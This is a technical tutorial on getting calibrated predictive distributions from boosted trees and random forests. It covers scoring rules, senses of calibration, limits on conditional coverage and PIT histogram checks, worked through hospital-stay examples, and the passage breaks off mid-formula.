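# Calibration of predictive distributions from tree ensembles and other flexible learners

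## Tree ensembles and predictive distributions

A predictive distribution is the probability distribution a model assigns to an unknown outcome, given the features of one case. For example, the outcome might be the length of a hospital stay, and the features might be the patient's age, diagnosis and type of admission. Most models for this kind of tabular data return a single best guess. A predictive distribution also gives the probability of a stay longer than ten days, or a range that should contain the actual stay nine times in ten. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the outcomes occur.

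Ensembles of decision trees have long been a standard choice for tabular data. In their usual form they produce point predictions, and getting a trustworthy distribution from them requires additional methods.

### Trees, boosting and forests

A regression tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the patient is older than 75. Each path of answers ends in a leaf, and the prediction for every case in that leaf is the mean outcome of the training cases that landed there. To grow the tree, an algorithm goes through the features and possible thresholds and picks the split that most reduces the squared error. If a split sends $n_L$ cases left and $n_R$ cases right, with mean outcomes $\bar y_L$ and $\bar y_R$, the reduction is

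$$\frac{n_L n_R}{n_L+n_R}\,(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2 .$$

The algorithm then splits each side in the same way until it reaches some limit on size.

Boosting adds up many small trees. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, gave a general recipe that works for many measures of error, and for squared error it becomes very simple. Start with the mean outcome as the prediction for everyone. Compute the residuals, meaning outcome minus current prediction. Fit a small tree $h_m$ to the residuals, add a fraction $\nu$ of it to the prediction, and repeat:

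$$F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\nu\,h_m(x).$$

The fraction $\nu$ is the learning rate. Take four patients, one feature (age), trees with a single split, and $\nu=0.5$:

| Age | Days in hospital | Start | Residual | After tree 1 | Residual | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 6 | −4 | 5 | −3 | 4 |
| 50 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 70 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 80 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

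The best first split separates the 80-year-old from the rest. It reduces the squared error by 48, while a split in the middle reduces it by 36. The mean residuals in its leaves are −2 and 6, and we add half of each mean to the predictions in that leaf. The middle split is best for the new residuals. Its leaf means are −2 and 2, and we again add half of each.

A smaller learning rate requires more trees but usually gives a more accurate model. In a simulation with 5,000 training cases, Friedman found that a learning rate of $\nu=1$ gave its lowest error after 15 trees, 0.48 times the error of the best constant prediction. At $\nu=0.125$, the lowest error came after 146 trees and was 0.32 times that of the constant prediction. Even smaller rates did not reduce the error further. Adding too many trees increases the error, especially at high learning rates, because the later trees fit noise in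 the training data.

A random forest averages large trees, each grown without using the residuals of the others. In the version from *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), each tree is grown on its own resample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and each split may use only a small random subset of the features. Both sources of randomness make the trees differ, and averaging helps most when their errors are weakly correlated. Adding trees does not cause overfitting, since the forest's error converges to a limit.

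Each tree is fit to $n$ cases drawn with replacement from the $n$ training cases. The draw misses any given case with probability $(1-1/n)^n$, or about 37% for large $n$, so each tree leaves out roughly a third of the data, called its out-of-bag cases. Averaging only the trees that left a case out gives a prediction for it that its own outcome did not influence. Breiman cites evidence that error estimates from these predictions are as accurate as those from a separate test set as large as the training set. The estimates are slightly too high in a small forest, because each prediction averages only about a third of the trees.

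### From one number to a distribution

For a new patient aged 85, the boosted ensemble in the table predicts a stay of 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 days. It gives the same prediction whether such patients stay between 9 and 11 days or between 2 and 40, because each leaf stores only a mean, not the spread around it. An ordinary regression forest has the same limitation.

Let $Y$ be the outcome and $x$ the features. The cumulative distribution function $F(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $Y$ is at most $y$ given $x$. Its slope, where it has one, is the density $f(y\mid x)$, and the area under the density between two values is the probability of an outcome between them. Inverting $F$ gives the quantiles. For a continuous outcome, the $\tau$-quantile $q_\tau$ is the value that $Y$ falls below with probability $\tau$. A central prediction interval with a nominal level of 90% runs from $q_{0.05}$ to $q_{0.95}$,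 and one with level $1-\alpha$ runs from $q_{\alpha/2}$ to $q_{1-\alpha/2}$.

Some outcomes have no density in the ordinary sense. In *Predicting days alive and out of hospital using ordinal-binning gradient-boosting regression*, Roesler, Boyle and colleagues (2026) counted the days that surgical patients in New Zealand spent alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after their operation. Of 168,750 patients in the test data, 1,698 had a count of 0 and only 34 had a count of 1, while 21.3% had the maximum of 89. The cumulative distribution function therefore jumps at both ends, which no bell curve can match, whatever its mean and width.

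The simplest way to turn boosted trees into a distribution is to treat the output of squared-error boosting as the mean of a normal distribution with constant variance, and to estimate that variance from the errors. Duan, Avati and colleagues (2020) describe this approach in *NGBoost* but say it has little use. That is a bit harsh, since one constant is enough when the noise has the same variance everywhere. But suppose half the patients have stays that scatter around a correct prediction with a standard deviation of 1 day, and the other half with one of 5 days. The pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1+25)/2}\approx 3.6$ days, and the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 5.9 days. If the noise is normal, this interval contains practically every outcome in the first half and 76% in the second. Coverage over all patients is 88%, which is close to the intended 90% even though coverage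 in each half is not.

So the spread has to depend on the features, but that alone doesn't guarantee good intervals. Roesler and colleagues tried NGBoost, a method from Duan and colleagues that fits a mean and a spread for each case, and its intervals were too wide.

There is also a question of what the spread should include. If $m(x)$ is the true mean outcome for patients with features $x$, and $\hat m(x)$ the model's estimate of it, the error for a new patient is

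$$Y-\hat m(x)=\underbrace{Y-m(x)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{m(x)-\hat m(x)}_{\text{model error}} .$$

The first term is noise in the outcome, which remains however much data one collects, unless one measures a new feature. Uncertainty about the second term is uncertainty about the fitted model, and more data of the same kind usually reduces it. Brophy and Lowd (2022), in *Instance-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Gradient-Boosted Regression Trees*, use the common labels, aleatoric for the first kind of uncertainty and epistemic for the second.

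A confidence interval for the mean accounts only for model error, while a prediction interval must also account for the variation in individual outcomes. With 100 comparable patients and a standard deviation of 5 days, the 95% confidence interval for the mean stay is about 1 day either way, while the 95% prediction interval for the next patient's stay is nearly 10 days either way. With 10,000 patients, the confidence interval shrinks to about a tenth of a day either way, and the prediction interval hardly changes. A confidence interval used as a prediction interval is therefore far too narrow.

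The opposite omission, ignoring model error, is milder, at least in classical statistics. A "plug-in" interval makes this omission by treating the fitted parameters as the true ones. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2021) report in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* that, under regularity conditions, the gap between its coverage (the share of outcomes that fall inside it) and the nominal level shrinks like $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. That result concerns parametric models and offers little reassurance about an ensemble with thousands of leaves.

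### Scoring a distribution

Each case supplies one outcome and never the true distribution, so nobody can compare the stated distribution with the truth directly. A scoring rule gets around this by assigning a penalty $S(P,y)$ when the model states distribution $P$ and outcome $y$ occurs; one then averages the penalty over many cases. The rule is proper if stating the true distribution $Q$ has the lowest expected penalty:

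$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,S(Q,Y)\le \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\,S(P,Y)\quad\text{for all }P \text{ and } Q.$$

It is strictly proper if only $P=Q$ reaches the minimum. Reasonable-looking rules can fail this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss one that adds the stated variance to the squared error of the stated mean. It seems to penalise both inaccuracy and width, but a forecaster who wants the best expected score should state a variance of zero, however uncertain the outcome. (They count high scores as good. The formulas here have the sign reversed, so lower is better.)

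Four rules recur in work on tree ensembles. The log score is

$$\text{LogS}(f,y)=-\log f(y),$$

and it punishes low density at the outcome that occurred, without limit as the density approaches zero. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works on the cumulative distribution function:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'| ,$$

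where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. It punishes probability placed far from the outcome, in the outcome's own units, and for a forecast that puts all its probability on one value it equals the absolute error.

For a single stated quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ there is the pinball loss,

$$\ell_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & y\ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & y<q,\end{cases}$$

which punishes misses on the two sides at different rates. At $\tau=0.9$, a day too low costs nine times as much as a day too high. And for an interval $[l,u]$ with nominal level $1-\alpha$, the interval score

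$$\text{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y)=(u-l)+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}$$

punishes width, plus any miss in proportion to its distance. For a 90% interval, each day of a miss costs as much as 20 days of width.

The last three are related through the pinball loss. The interval score is $2/\alpha$ times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two endpoints, and the CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all levels from 0 to 1. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) describes the CRPS as measuring performance across all quantiles and the interval score as measuring it at two.

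The log score penalizes extreme misses much more heavily than the CRPS does. Suppose the outcome is 5, and two models predict normal distributions with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 3. Their log scores are 13.4 and 3.4, while their CRPS values are 4.4 and 3.4, a much smaller gap even though the first model gave almost no probability to an outcome that extreme. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that the CRPS can be lenient towards such misses. However, Gneiting and Raftery note that when outcomes take only certain values, such as whole days, the log score rewards artificial spikes of density on those values, a problem that arose in a 2005 forecasting challenge.

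Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, stress that every proper scoring rule ranks the true distribution best, but different rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with infinitely many cases. Every model in practice is imperfect, so a claim that one outperforms another should specify the scoring rule.

### Training, calibration and test data

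In the four-patient table, the sum of squared residuals falls from 56 to 20 to 8, and more trees would push it towards zero, even though the patients' stays have not become more predictable. Errors on the training data understate errors on new cases, so a spread estimated from them is too narrow.

The usual remedy is to split the data into three parts. The trees are fitted to the training data, some of which may be used to choose the number of trees. The calibration set is not used for fitting, so the model's errors on it better reflect its errors on new data and can be used to learn a correction to its predictive distributions or intervals. The test set is used only to evaluate the result, since a correction will look good on the cases used to learn it.

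Roesler and colleagues split their data by year of operation, with 2,239,441 patients from 2010 to 2022 for training, 177,395 from 2023 for tuning the model, and 168,750 from 2024 for the test. A split by date resembles actual use, where the model is applied to next year's patients, and it can expose changes over time that a random split would hide. Holding data back is a more serious problem when the dataset is small. Random forests have an advantage there, because their out-of-bag cases provide held-out errors while every case still contributes to the fit.

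### What a wrong spread costs

Suppose a hospital reserves bed-days for each surgical patient in advance. A reserved day costs $C$ whether or not the patient uses it. A day beyond the reservation costs $L$, perhaps because staff have to cancel another operation. The hospital minimizes its expected cost by reserving the $1-C/L$ quantile of the patient's length of stay, which is the 90% quantile if $L$ is ten times $C$. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) applies the pinball loss at the same level.

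If the two halves from before, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 days, both have an expected stay of 15 days, the right reservations are 16.3 days for the first half and 21.4 for the second. A model with perfect means and one pooled spread gives everyone 19.6 days. Patients in the first half then get 3.3 more reserved days each than they should, and patients in the second half outstay their reservation 18% of the time instead of 10%. Excluding the 15 days that both plans pay for, the average cost per patient rises by a third, from $5.3C$ to $7.0C$.

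## What it means for a predictive distribution to be calibrated

In the hospital example, the model with one pooled spread had nearly the right coverage over all patients, but not in either half. Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on whether we assess it over all cases, over cases that received the same predictive distribution, or over cases with the same features.

### Four senses of calibration

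A fitted model gives a predictive distribution $F$ for the outcome $Y$ of a randomly drawn new case with features $X$. $F$ depends on $X$, so it varies from case to case.

Marginal calibration compares averages over all cases. For every threshold $y$, the average stated probability of an outcome of at most $y$ must equal the true share of such outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}[F(y)]=\mathbb{P}(Y\le y)\quad\text{for all } y.$$

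If the stated probabilities of a stay longer than ten days average 15%, then 15% of patients should stay longer than ten days, regardless of which patients they are.

Probabilistic calibration concerns where each outcome lands within its own predictive distribution. The PIT value (for probability integral transform) is $F(Y)$, so a stay that falls exactly on the stated 80% quantile has a PIT value of 0.8. The PIT values must be uniform between 0 and 1:

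$$\mathbb{P}(F(Y)\le p)=p\quad\text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

If $F$ jumps at some value, an outcome equal to that value gets a PIT value drawn uniformly from the range of the jump. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the maximum of 89 days at home, a patient who reaches the maximum gets a PIT value drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1.

Auto-calibration is much more demanding. Collect all the cases for which the model stated one particular distribution. Their outcomes must follow that distribution:

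$$\mathbb{P}(Y\le y\mid F)=F(y)\quad\text{for all } y.$$

Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, describe this as the strongest sense that refers only to forecasts and outcomes. Calibration conditional on all features goes further and requires

$$\mathbb{P}(Y\le y\mid X)=F(y)\quad\text{for all } y,$$

so the model must state the true distribution for essentially every combination of features. Other names for it are strong calibration and individual calibration. It is always relative to the features in the table. A forecast that is perfect given age and diagnosis can stop being perfect once the hospital also records blood pressure.

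Calibration conditional on all features implies auto-calibration, because cases with the same features get the same forecast, and one can average over all the feature values that lead to it. Auto-calibration in turn implies both marginal and probabilistic calibration. Neither of these two implies the other, and even together they don't imply auto-calibration, as Gneiting and Resin (2021) showed in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. Put in terms of hospital stays of up to three weeks, their counterexample has three forecasts, each used for a third of the patients:

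| Stated probabilities for weeks 1, 2 and 3 | True frequencies |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

Both columns average to a third for each week, so marginal calibration holds. If stays are spread evenly within each week, in the forecasts and in reality, the PIT values are also uniform. For example, the shares of PIT values below 0.25 are 25%, 10% and 40% in the three rows, which average to 25%. The forecast in every row is still wrong. Probabilistic calibration and auto-calibration coincide only when the outcome is yes-or-no.

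The gap between auto-calibration and calibration given all features is easiest to see with means instead of whole distributions. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (Gatti, 2026) gives a toy example that can be read as insurance pricing. Three types of customer have expected costs of 2, 6 and 10, and make up a half, a quarter and a quarter of customers. A model that predicts 2, 8 and 8 is auto-calibrated for means, since the customers with a prediction of 8 do cost 8 on average. An insurer that charged these prices would break even at each price, but customers with an expected cost of 6 would overpay by 2 and those with an expected cost of 10 would underpay by 2. A model that predicts 5 for everyone is also auto-calibrated for means, because 5 is the average cost across all customers.

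Marginal coverage is the share of all outcomes that fall inside their prediction intervals. Probabilistic calibration ensures that this share is correct for central intervals at every level, but marginal calibration, despite its name, does not. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a forecaster draws a few outcomes from the true distribution and predicts that the next outcome will equal one of them, each with the same probability. Over many repetitions, the average forecast is exactly right, so marginal calibration holds. But with nine draws from a continuous distribution, the next outcome is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore falls between the smallest and the largest draw only 80% of the time, while the forecast puts the probability at 100%. A tree leaf with nine training cases gives much the same kind of forecast if one reads its outcomes as a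 distribution.

### Four forecasters

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, tried out the definitions on imaginary forecasters. In each case nature draws a signal $m$ from a standard normal distribution, and then an outcome from $N(m,1)$, the normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1. Over all cases the outcomes follow $N(0,2)$, since the two variances add. The signal plays the role of the features. Here are four of the forecasters:

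| Forecaster | Stated distribution | Marginal | Probabilistic | Auto | Given $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $N(m,1)$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Climatological | $N(0,2)$ | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unfocused | half $N(m,1)$, half $N(m+1,1)$ or $N(m-1,1)$ | no | yes | no | no |
| Sign-reversed | $N(-m,1)$ | yes | no | no | no |

The ideal forecaster always states the true distribution of the outcome given the signal. The climatological forecaster, named after weather forecasts based on long-run averages, ignores the signal and always states the overall distribution of outcomes, $N(0,2)$. It is auto-calibrated because it gives the same forecast in every case, and the outcomes across all cases follow that distribution. But it can be far off for a given signal. Its 90% interval, about −2.33 to 2.33, contains 98% of outcomes when $m=0$ but only 63% when $m=2$.

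The sign-reversed forecaster is a second case of perfect marginal calibration with bad marginal coverage. It centres its forecast at $-m$ instead of $m$. Because $m$ and $-m$ are equally likely, its forecasts still average out to $N(0,2)$, which is all that marginal calibration requires. But the difference between the outcome and the centre of the forecast has a variance of 5 instead of 1, so its 90% intervals contain only 54% of outcomes.

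The unfocused forecaster is the subtle one. It knows $m$, but mixes in a second normal distribution one unit above or below, at random. Why are its PIT values uniform? Measure outcomes from $m$, and write $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When the extra component is above, the stated probability of an outcome below $x$ is $\tfrac12[\Phi(x)+\Phi(x-1)]$. Let $x$ be the point where this equals $p$. The true probability below $x$ is $\Phi(x)$, which is more than $p$. When the extra component is below, the whole forecast sits one unit lower, so its $p$-quantile is $x-1$ and the true probability below that is $\Phi(x-1)$, which is less than $p$. The two situations are equally common, so the PIT value is at most $p$ with probability

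$$\tfrac12\,[\Phi(x)+\Phi(x-1)]=p .$$

The errors cancel exactly, but not in the average forecast, which has a variance of 2.5 where the outcomes have 2. Marginal calibration therefore fails, and so does auto-calibration. For example, when the two components lie at 1 and 2, the signal could have been either, but 1 is more likely because signals near zero are more common. The forecast mean is 1.5, while the outcomes in these cases average 1.18.

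By symmetry, the unfocused forecaster's central 90% intervals contain exactly 90% of outcomes for every value of the signal, whichever side the extra component is on. But the misses are uneven. When the extra component is above, 9% of outcomes fall below the interval and 1% above it. Correct coverage at every feature value and every nominal level is therefore a weaker property than a correct distribution. A hospital that cares about long stays would need the upper quantile itself to be correct.

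Gneiting and colleagues built their examples partly to show that uniform PIT values establish little about a forecast. In one example, from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, a master forecaster assigns each case at random to one of three students. The first always states a mean that is 0.5 too high, the second a mean that is 0.5 too low, and the third a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast is wrong, but the distribution of the PIT values differs from uniform by at most 0.0032 at any point. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of outcomes.

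### Sharpness, and what a score mixes together

The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated but not very useful. Its 90% intervals are 4.65 wide, while the ideal forecaster's are 3.29 wide. Both have the right coverage, so a user would prefer the narrower ones. Gneiting and colleagues generalized this preference into the principle of maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions, subject to calibration. Sharpness means how concentrated the distributions are, and it depends on the forecasts alone. It is worthless by itself, since the sign-reversed forecaster's intervals are exactly as narrow as the ideal forecaster's.

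How well the principle works depends on which definition of calibration we use. It is safe under auto-calibration, at least if we measure spread by variance. An auto-calibrated forecast's stated variance equals the variance of outcomes among the cases that share that forecast. These cases may have different true means, which can only add variance, so on average no auto-calibrated forecast is narrower than the ideal one.

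Probabilistic calibration gives no such protection, as an example based on a construction by Gneiting and colleagues shows. Outcomes are normal with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 4 in half the cases and 1 in the other half. The forecast for the noisy half is an equal mixture of mean-0 normal distributions with standard deviations 4 and 2. For the quiet half, the standard deviations in the mixture are 2 and 1. These forecasts are too narrow for the noisy cases and too wide for the quiet ones, but their PIT values are exactly uniform. Their average variance is 6.25, against 8.5 for the true distributions, so someone who picked the sharpest model among those with uniform PIT values would choose these forecasts over the correct ones. This is worrying because a model that partly fails to learn how the spread depends on the features errs in the same direction.

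A proper scoring rule rewards calibration and sharpness in a single number. Gneiting and Resin use a decomposition that separates the parts again. Let $G$ be the true distribution of outcomes among cases with the forecast $F$, and $R$ the distribution of outcomes over all cases. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(F,Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,S(F,Y)-\mathbb{E}\,S(G,Y)}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}\,S(R,Y)-\mathbb{E}\,S(G,Y)\big)}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,S(R,Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

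Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall distribution, and no model can change it. Discrimination is the improvement that the model's forecasts would bring if one replaced each of them by the distribution that outcomes actually follow when the model makes it. Miscalibration is the penalty for stating $F$ instead of $G$. If the rule is proper, neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative, because $G$ is the best possible statement for the cases in question. For the four forecasters, the CRPS works out as follows:

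| Forecaster | Width of 90% interval | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0 | 0.564 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 0.798 | 0.180 | 0.014 | 0.632 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Sign-reversed | 3.29 | 0.798 | 0.234 | 0.826 | 1.390 |

The unfocused forecaster scores much better than the climatological one, although only the climatological one is auto-calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues found the same order in their simulation, where the average CRPS was 0.63 for the unfocused forecaster and 0.78 for the climatological one, and the log score gave the same ranking. The ranking is reasonable because the unfocused forecasts are more informative. But a model can score better and still be worse calibrated, so CRPS alone can't show which of two models has the more trustworthy probabilities.

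The miscalibration term is also the most that recalibration can improve the score if the correction uses only the stated distribution. The best such correction replaces $F$ by $G$, which would improve the unfocused forecaster's score by 0.014 and leave the climatological forecaster's score unchanged. It would improve the sign-reversed forecaster's score by 0.826 and make that forecaster ideal, because its forecasts contain all the information in the signal, but with the wrong sign.

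With real data, $G$ is unknown. A boosted model may produce a slightly different distribution for nearly every case, so there are no groups of cases with identical forecasts to compare with their outcomes. Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for numerical outcomes. Practical checks, such as histograms of PIT values, therefore test weaker senses of calibration. Most estimates of the miscalibration term also use a weaker sense, and their values depend on which one is chosen.

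### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every case

A patient would want calibration given all features. No method can be expected to achieve this on arbitrary data, or even the weaker property of correct coverage for every patient.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference between marginal and conditional coverage with a doctor who gives each patient a range for the effect of a drug. If the ranges have 95% marginal coverage, 95% of them contain the true effect. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients to keep the overall rate at 95%. With 95% conditional coverage, each patient's range has a 95% chance of containing the true effect, whatever the patient's features.

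Milder versions of this occur in real data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, trained boosted trees to recognize spam in a collection of 4,601 emails and used held-out emails to build sets of labels that should miss the right label 5% of the time. Over eight runs with different random splits, the sets missed it for 5.8% of test emails on average. The rate was 6.7% for emails with few dollar signs and 2.9% for emails with many.

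Written out for an interval $C(x)$ that a method constructs from $n$ training cases, the guarantee one would like is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y\in C(x)\mid X=x\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for almost every feature value $x$ and for every possible distribution of the data. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that a method can satisfy this only by giving infinitely long intervals, except at feature values that a positive share of all cases have in common. Vovk gave a version with a short proof, which runs roughly like this.

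Suppose a method is said to guarantee 90% conditional coverage in every population, and for patients in some region of the feature space it returns an interval at most 20 days long half of the time. Within that region, consider a smaller one that contains only one patient in ten million. With 10,000 training patients, the chance that any of them comes from the smaller region is about 0.1%. Now suppose a second population differs from the first only inside the smaller region, where outcomes are spread evenly over a range of 2,000 days. The training data would almost certainly look the same, so the method would still return a short interval about half of the time for patients in the smaller region. Each short interval would contain at most 1% of the outcomes there. Even if all the other intervals were infinitely long, coverage in the smaller region would be no more than about 51%, which contradicts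 the 90% guarantee.

The argument works for any finite length, since one can always spread the outcomes more widely, so the interval must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A useless method achieves this minimum by returning the whole number line with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise.

The exception for shared feature values matters when a table has only a few categories. If the only features are sex and type of admission, a method can treat each combination separately and will have plenty of cases for each. The exception usually doesn't apply if even one feature is continuous. It applies in principle with thirty categorical features, but most new patients will have a combination that no training patient had.

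Barber and colleagues showed that it hardly helps to weaken the requirement to correct coverage in every group that makes up at least a given share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to meet this weaker requirement is to raise the marginal coverage so far that even if all the misses fell in one group, that group would still have correct coverage. For 95% coverage in every group of at least 10%, overall misses must not exceed 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so the intervals need 99.5% marginal coverage. With normal errors of constant spread, that makes them 43% wider than intervals with 95% marginal coverage. For groups of 1%, they would be 78% wider. Their main theorem is that when the features are continuous, no method with such a guarantee can do essentially better than this crude one. "Every group" includes arbitrary sets of patients with nothing in common, and there are too many of those for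 the data to rule out a problem in each.

These theorems are about guarantees that hold for any data distribution. They don't imply that a particular model has bad coverage anywhere. If similar patients have similar outcomes, a good model may come close to calibration given all features, and the second world in the proof will never occur. But one can't certify this from the data alone.

Stronger guarantees are possible under assumptions about the data. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact conditional coverage at every feature value if the true relationship is linear and the noise is normal with constant variance. Few people who use boosted trees would accept those assumptions. Lei and Wasserman assume only smoothness and similar conditions, and construct intervals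 whose conditional coverage approaches the nominal level as the data grow. In *LoBoost*, Santos, Coscrato and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for boosted trees, using groups of cases that land in the same leaves. Coverage at a single feature value approaches the nominal level if the group around it contains more and more calibration cases and their errors become more and more alike. Neither result shows how close conditional coverage is to the nominal level for a given finite dataset.

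Without such assumptions, a method can still guarantee marginal coverage. It can also guarantee coverage within groups fixed in advance, such as men under 25, if each group has enough calibration cases. For collections between a short list of groups and all possible groups, the width of the intervals depends on how rich the collection is. Barber and colleagues consider, for example, all neighbourhoods of similar patients that contain at least a share $\delta$ of the population. With few features and many cases, a method can guarantee coverage in all of these with intervals of reasonable width. With more than about twice as many features as cases, the intervals must be as wide as those needed to guarantee coverage in every possible group.

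## Checking calibration with the probability integral transform and coverage

For each case, a test set gives one predictive distribution, with CDF $F$, and one outcome $Y$. This is enough to check probabilistic calibration, because the PIT values $F(Y)$ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage checks use the same information in another form. Both checks average over all cases, so one also has to search for groups in which the distributions are wrong.

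### Why PIT values are uniform

Suppose a model states the true distribution $F$ for a case, and $F$ is continuous and strictly increasing. The PIT value is at most $p$ exactly when the outcome is at most the $p$-quantile, so

$$\mathbb{P}\big(F(Y)\le p\big)=\mathbb{P}\big(Y\le F^{-1}(p)\big)=F\big(F^{-1}(p)\big)=p .$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $F$, so the PIT values of a 30-year-old with a short expected stay and an 85-year-old with a long one are still uniform when pooled. No two cases need to share a forecast, which matters for boosted trees because they may predict a different distribution for nearly every case.

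If the outcomes follow some other distribution $G$, the same steps give $\mathbb{P}(F(Y)\le p)=G(F^{-1}(p))$. For example, if outcomes follow $N(0,1)$ and the model predicts a normal distribution with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.8, the share of PIT values up to $p$ is $\Phi(0.8\,\Phi^{-1}(p))$. (The outcome here can be thought of as the error of a perfect mean prediction, in units of its true standard deviation.) At $p=0.1$, the model's quantile is −1.03 while the true one is −1.28, so 15.3% of outcomes fall below the model's 10% quantile.

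### Reading the histogram

The usual display is a histogram of the PIT values. Here is the share of cases in each tenth for the model with standard deviation 0.8, for one that states 1.25, and for one that has the right standard deviation but a mean 0.3 too high:

| PIT value | Std. dev. 0.8 | Std. dev. 1.25 | Mean 0.3 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 15.3% | 5.5% | 16.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 9.8% | 9.2% | 13.1% |
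| 0.2 to 0.3 | 8.7% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 8.2% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 8.0% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 8.0% | 12.4% | 9.2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 8.2% | 12.0% | 8.5% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 8.7% | 11.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 9.8% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 15.3% | 5.5% | 5.7% |

Distributions that are too narrow give a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land in their tails. Distributions that are too wide give a hump. A bias gives a slope; for example, when the stated distributions sit too high, outcomes land low in them, so the histogram falls from left to right. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows, in a simulation of 10,000 cases, the U with a stated standard deviation of 0.75 and the hump with 1.25.

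In the first column, nearly all the excess is in the outermost tenths, and the tenths next to them are slightly below 10%. This is clearer with twenty bins, where each end bin holds 9.4% of cases instead of 5%. Gneiting and colleagues consider 10 or 20 bins generally adequate.

Real histograms need not match any of these patterns. Lengths of stay are skewed, so suppose the true distribution is exponential with mean 1 and the model predicts $N(1,1)$, which has the right mean and standard deviation. No outcome is below zero, so no PIT value is below 0.16. In a histogram with ten equal bins, the bin from 0.2 to 0.3 holds 23% of cases. The share per bin then falls to about 6% before rising to 10% in the last bin. The 90% interval covers 93% of outcomes, which looks harmless, but every miss is a stay longer than the upper limit.

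### Counts and outcomes with spikes

The proof requires $F$ to be continuous. When $F$ jumps, PIT values are not uniform even for a perfect forecast, as *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* notes for whole-number outcomes. For example, 21.3% of the surgical patients in New Zealand had the maximum of 89 days at home. Suppose a model correctly gives every patient this same distribution of days at home. All patients with 89 days then get a PIT value of exactly 1, so the top bin of a ten-bin histogram holds 21% of cases and the bin below it holds none.

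The remedy is the random draw from the definition of probabilistic calibration. With $F(y^-)$ as the stated probability of an outcome strictly below $y$, and $V$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the randomised PIT value is

$$U=F(y^-)+V\,\big(F(y)-F(y^-)\big).$$

For a value $p$ inside a jump from $a$ to $b$, $U\le p$ in two cases. Either the outcome lies below the jump, which has probability $a$, or it lies at the jump and $V\le (p-a)/(b-a)$, which has probability $p-a$. These probabilities sum to $p$, as required for a uniform distribution.

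The random draws make the histogram slightly different each time. One can avoid that by spreading each case evenly over its jump. A patient who reaches 89 days when the model gave that a probability of 0.2 then counts as half a case in each of the top two tenths. *Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) uses a formula of this kind, proposed by Czado and colleagues in 2009. It averages

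$$\bar F(u)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min\left\{1,\ \max\left\{0,\ \frac{u-F_i(y_i^-)}{F_i(y_i)-F_i(y_i^-)}\right\}\right\}$$

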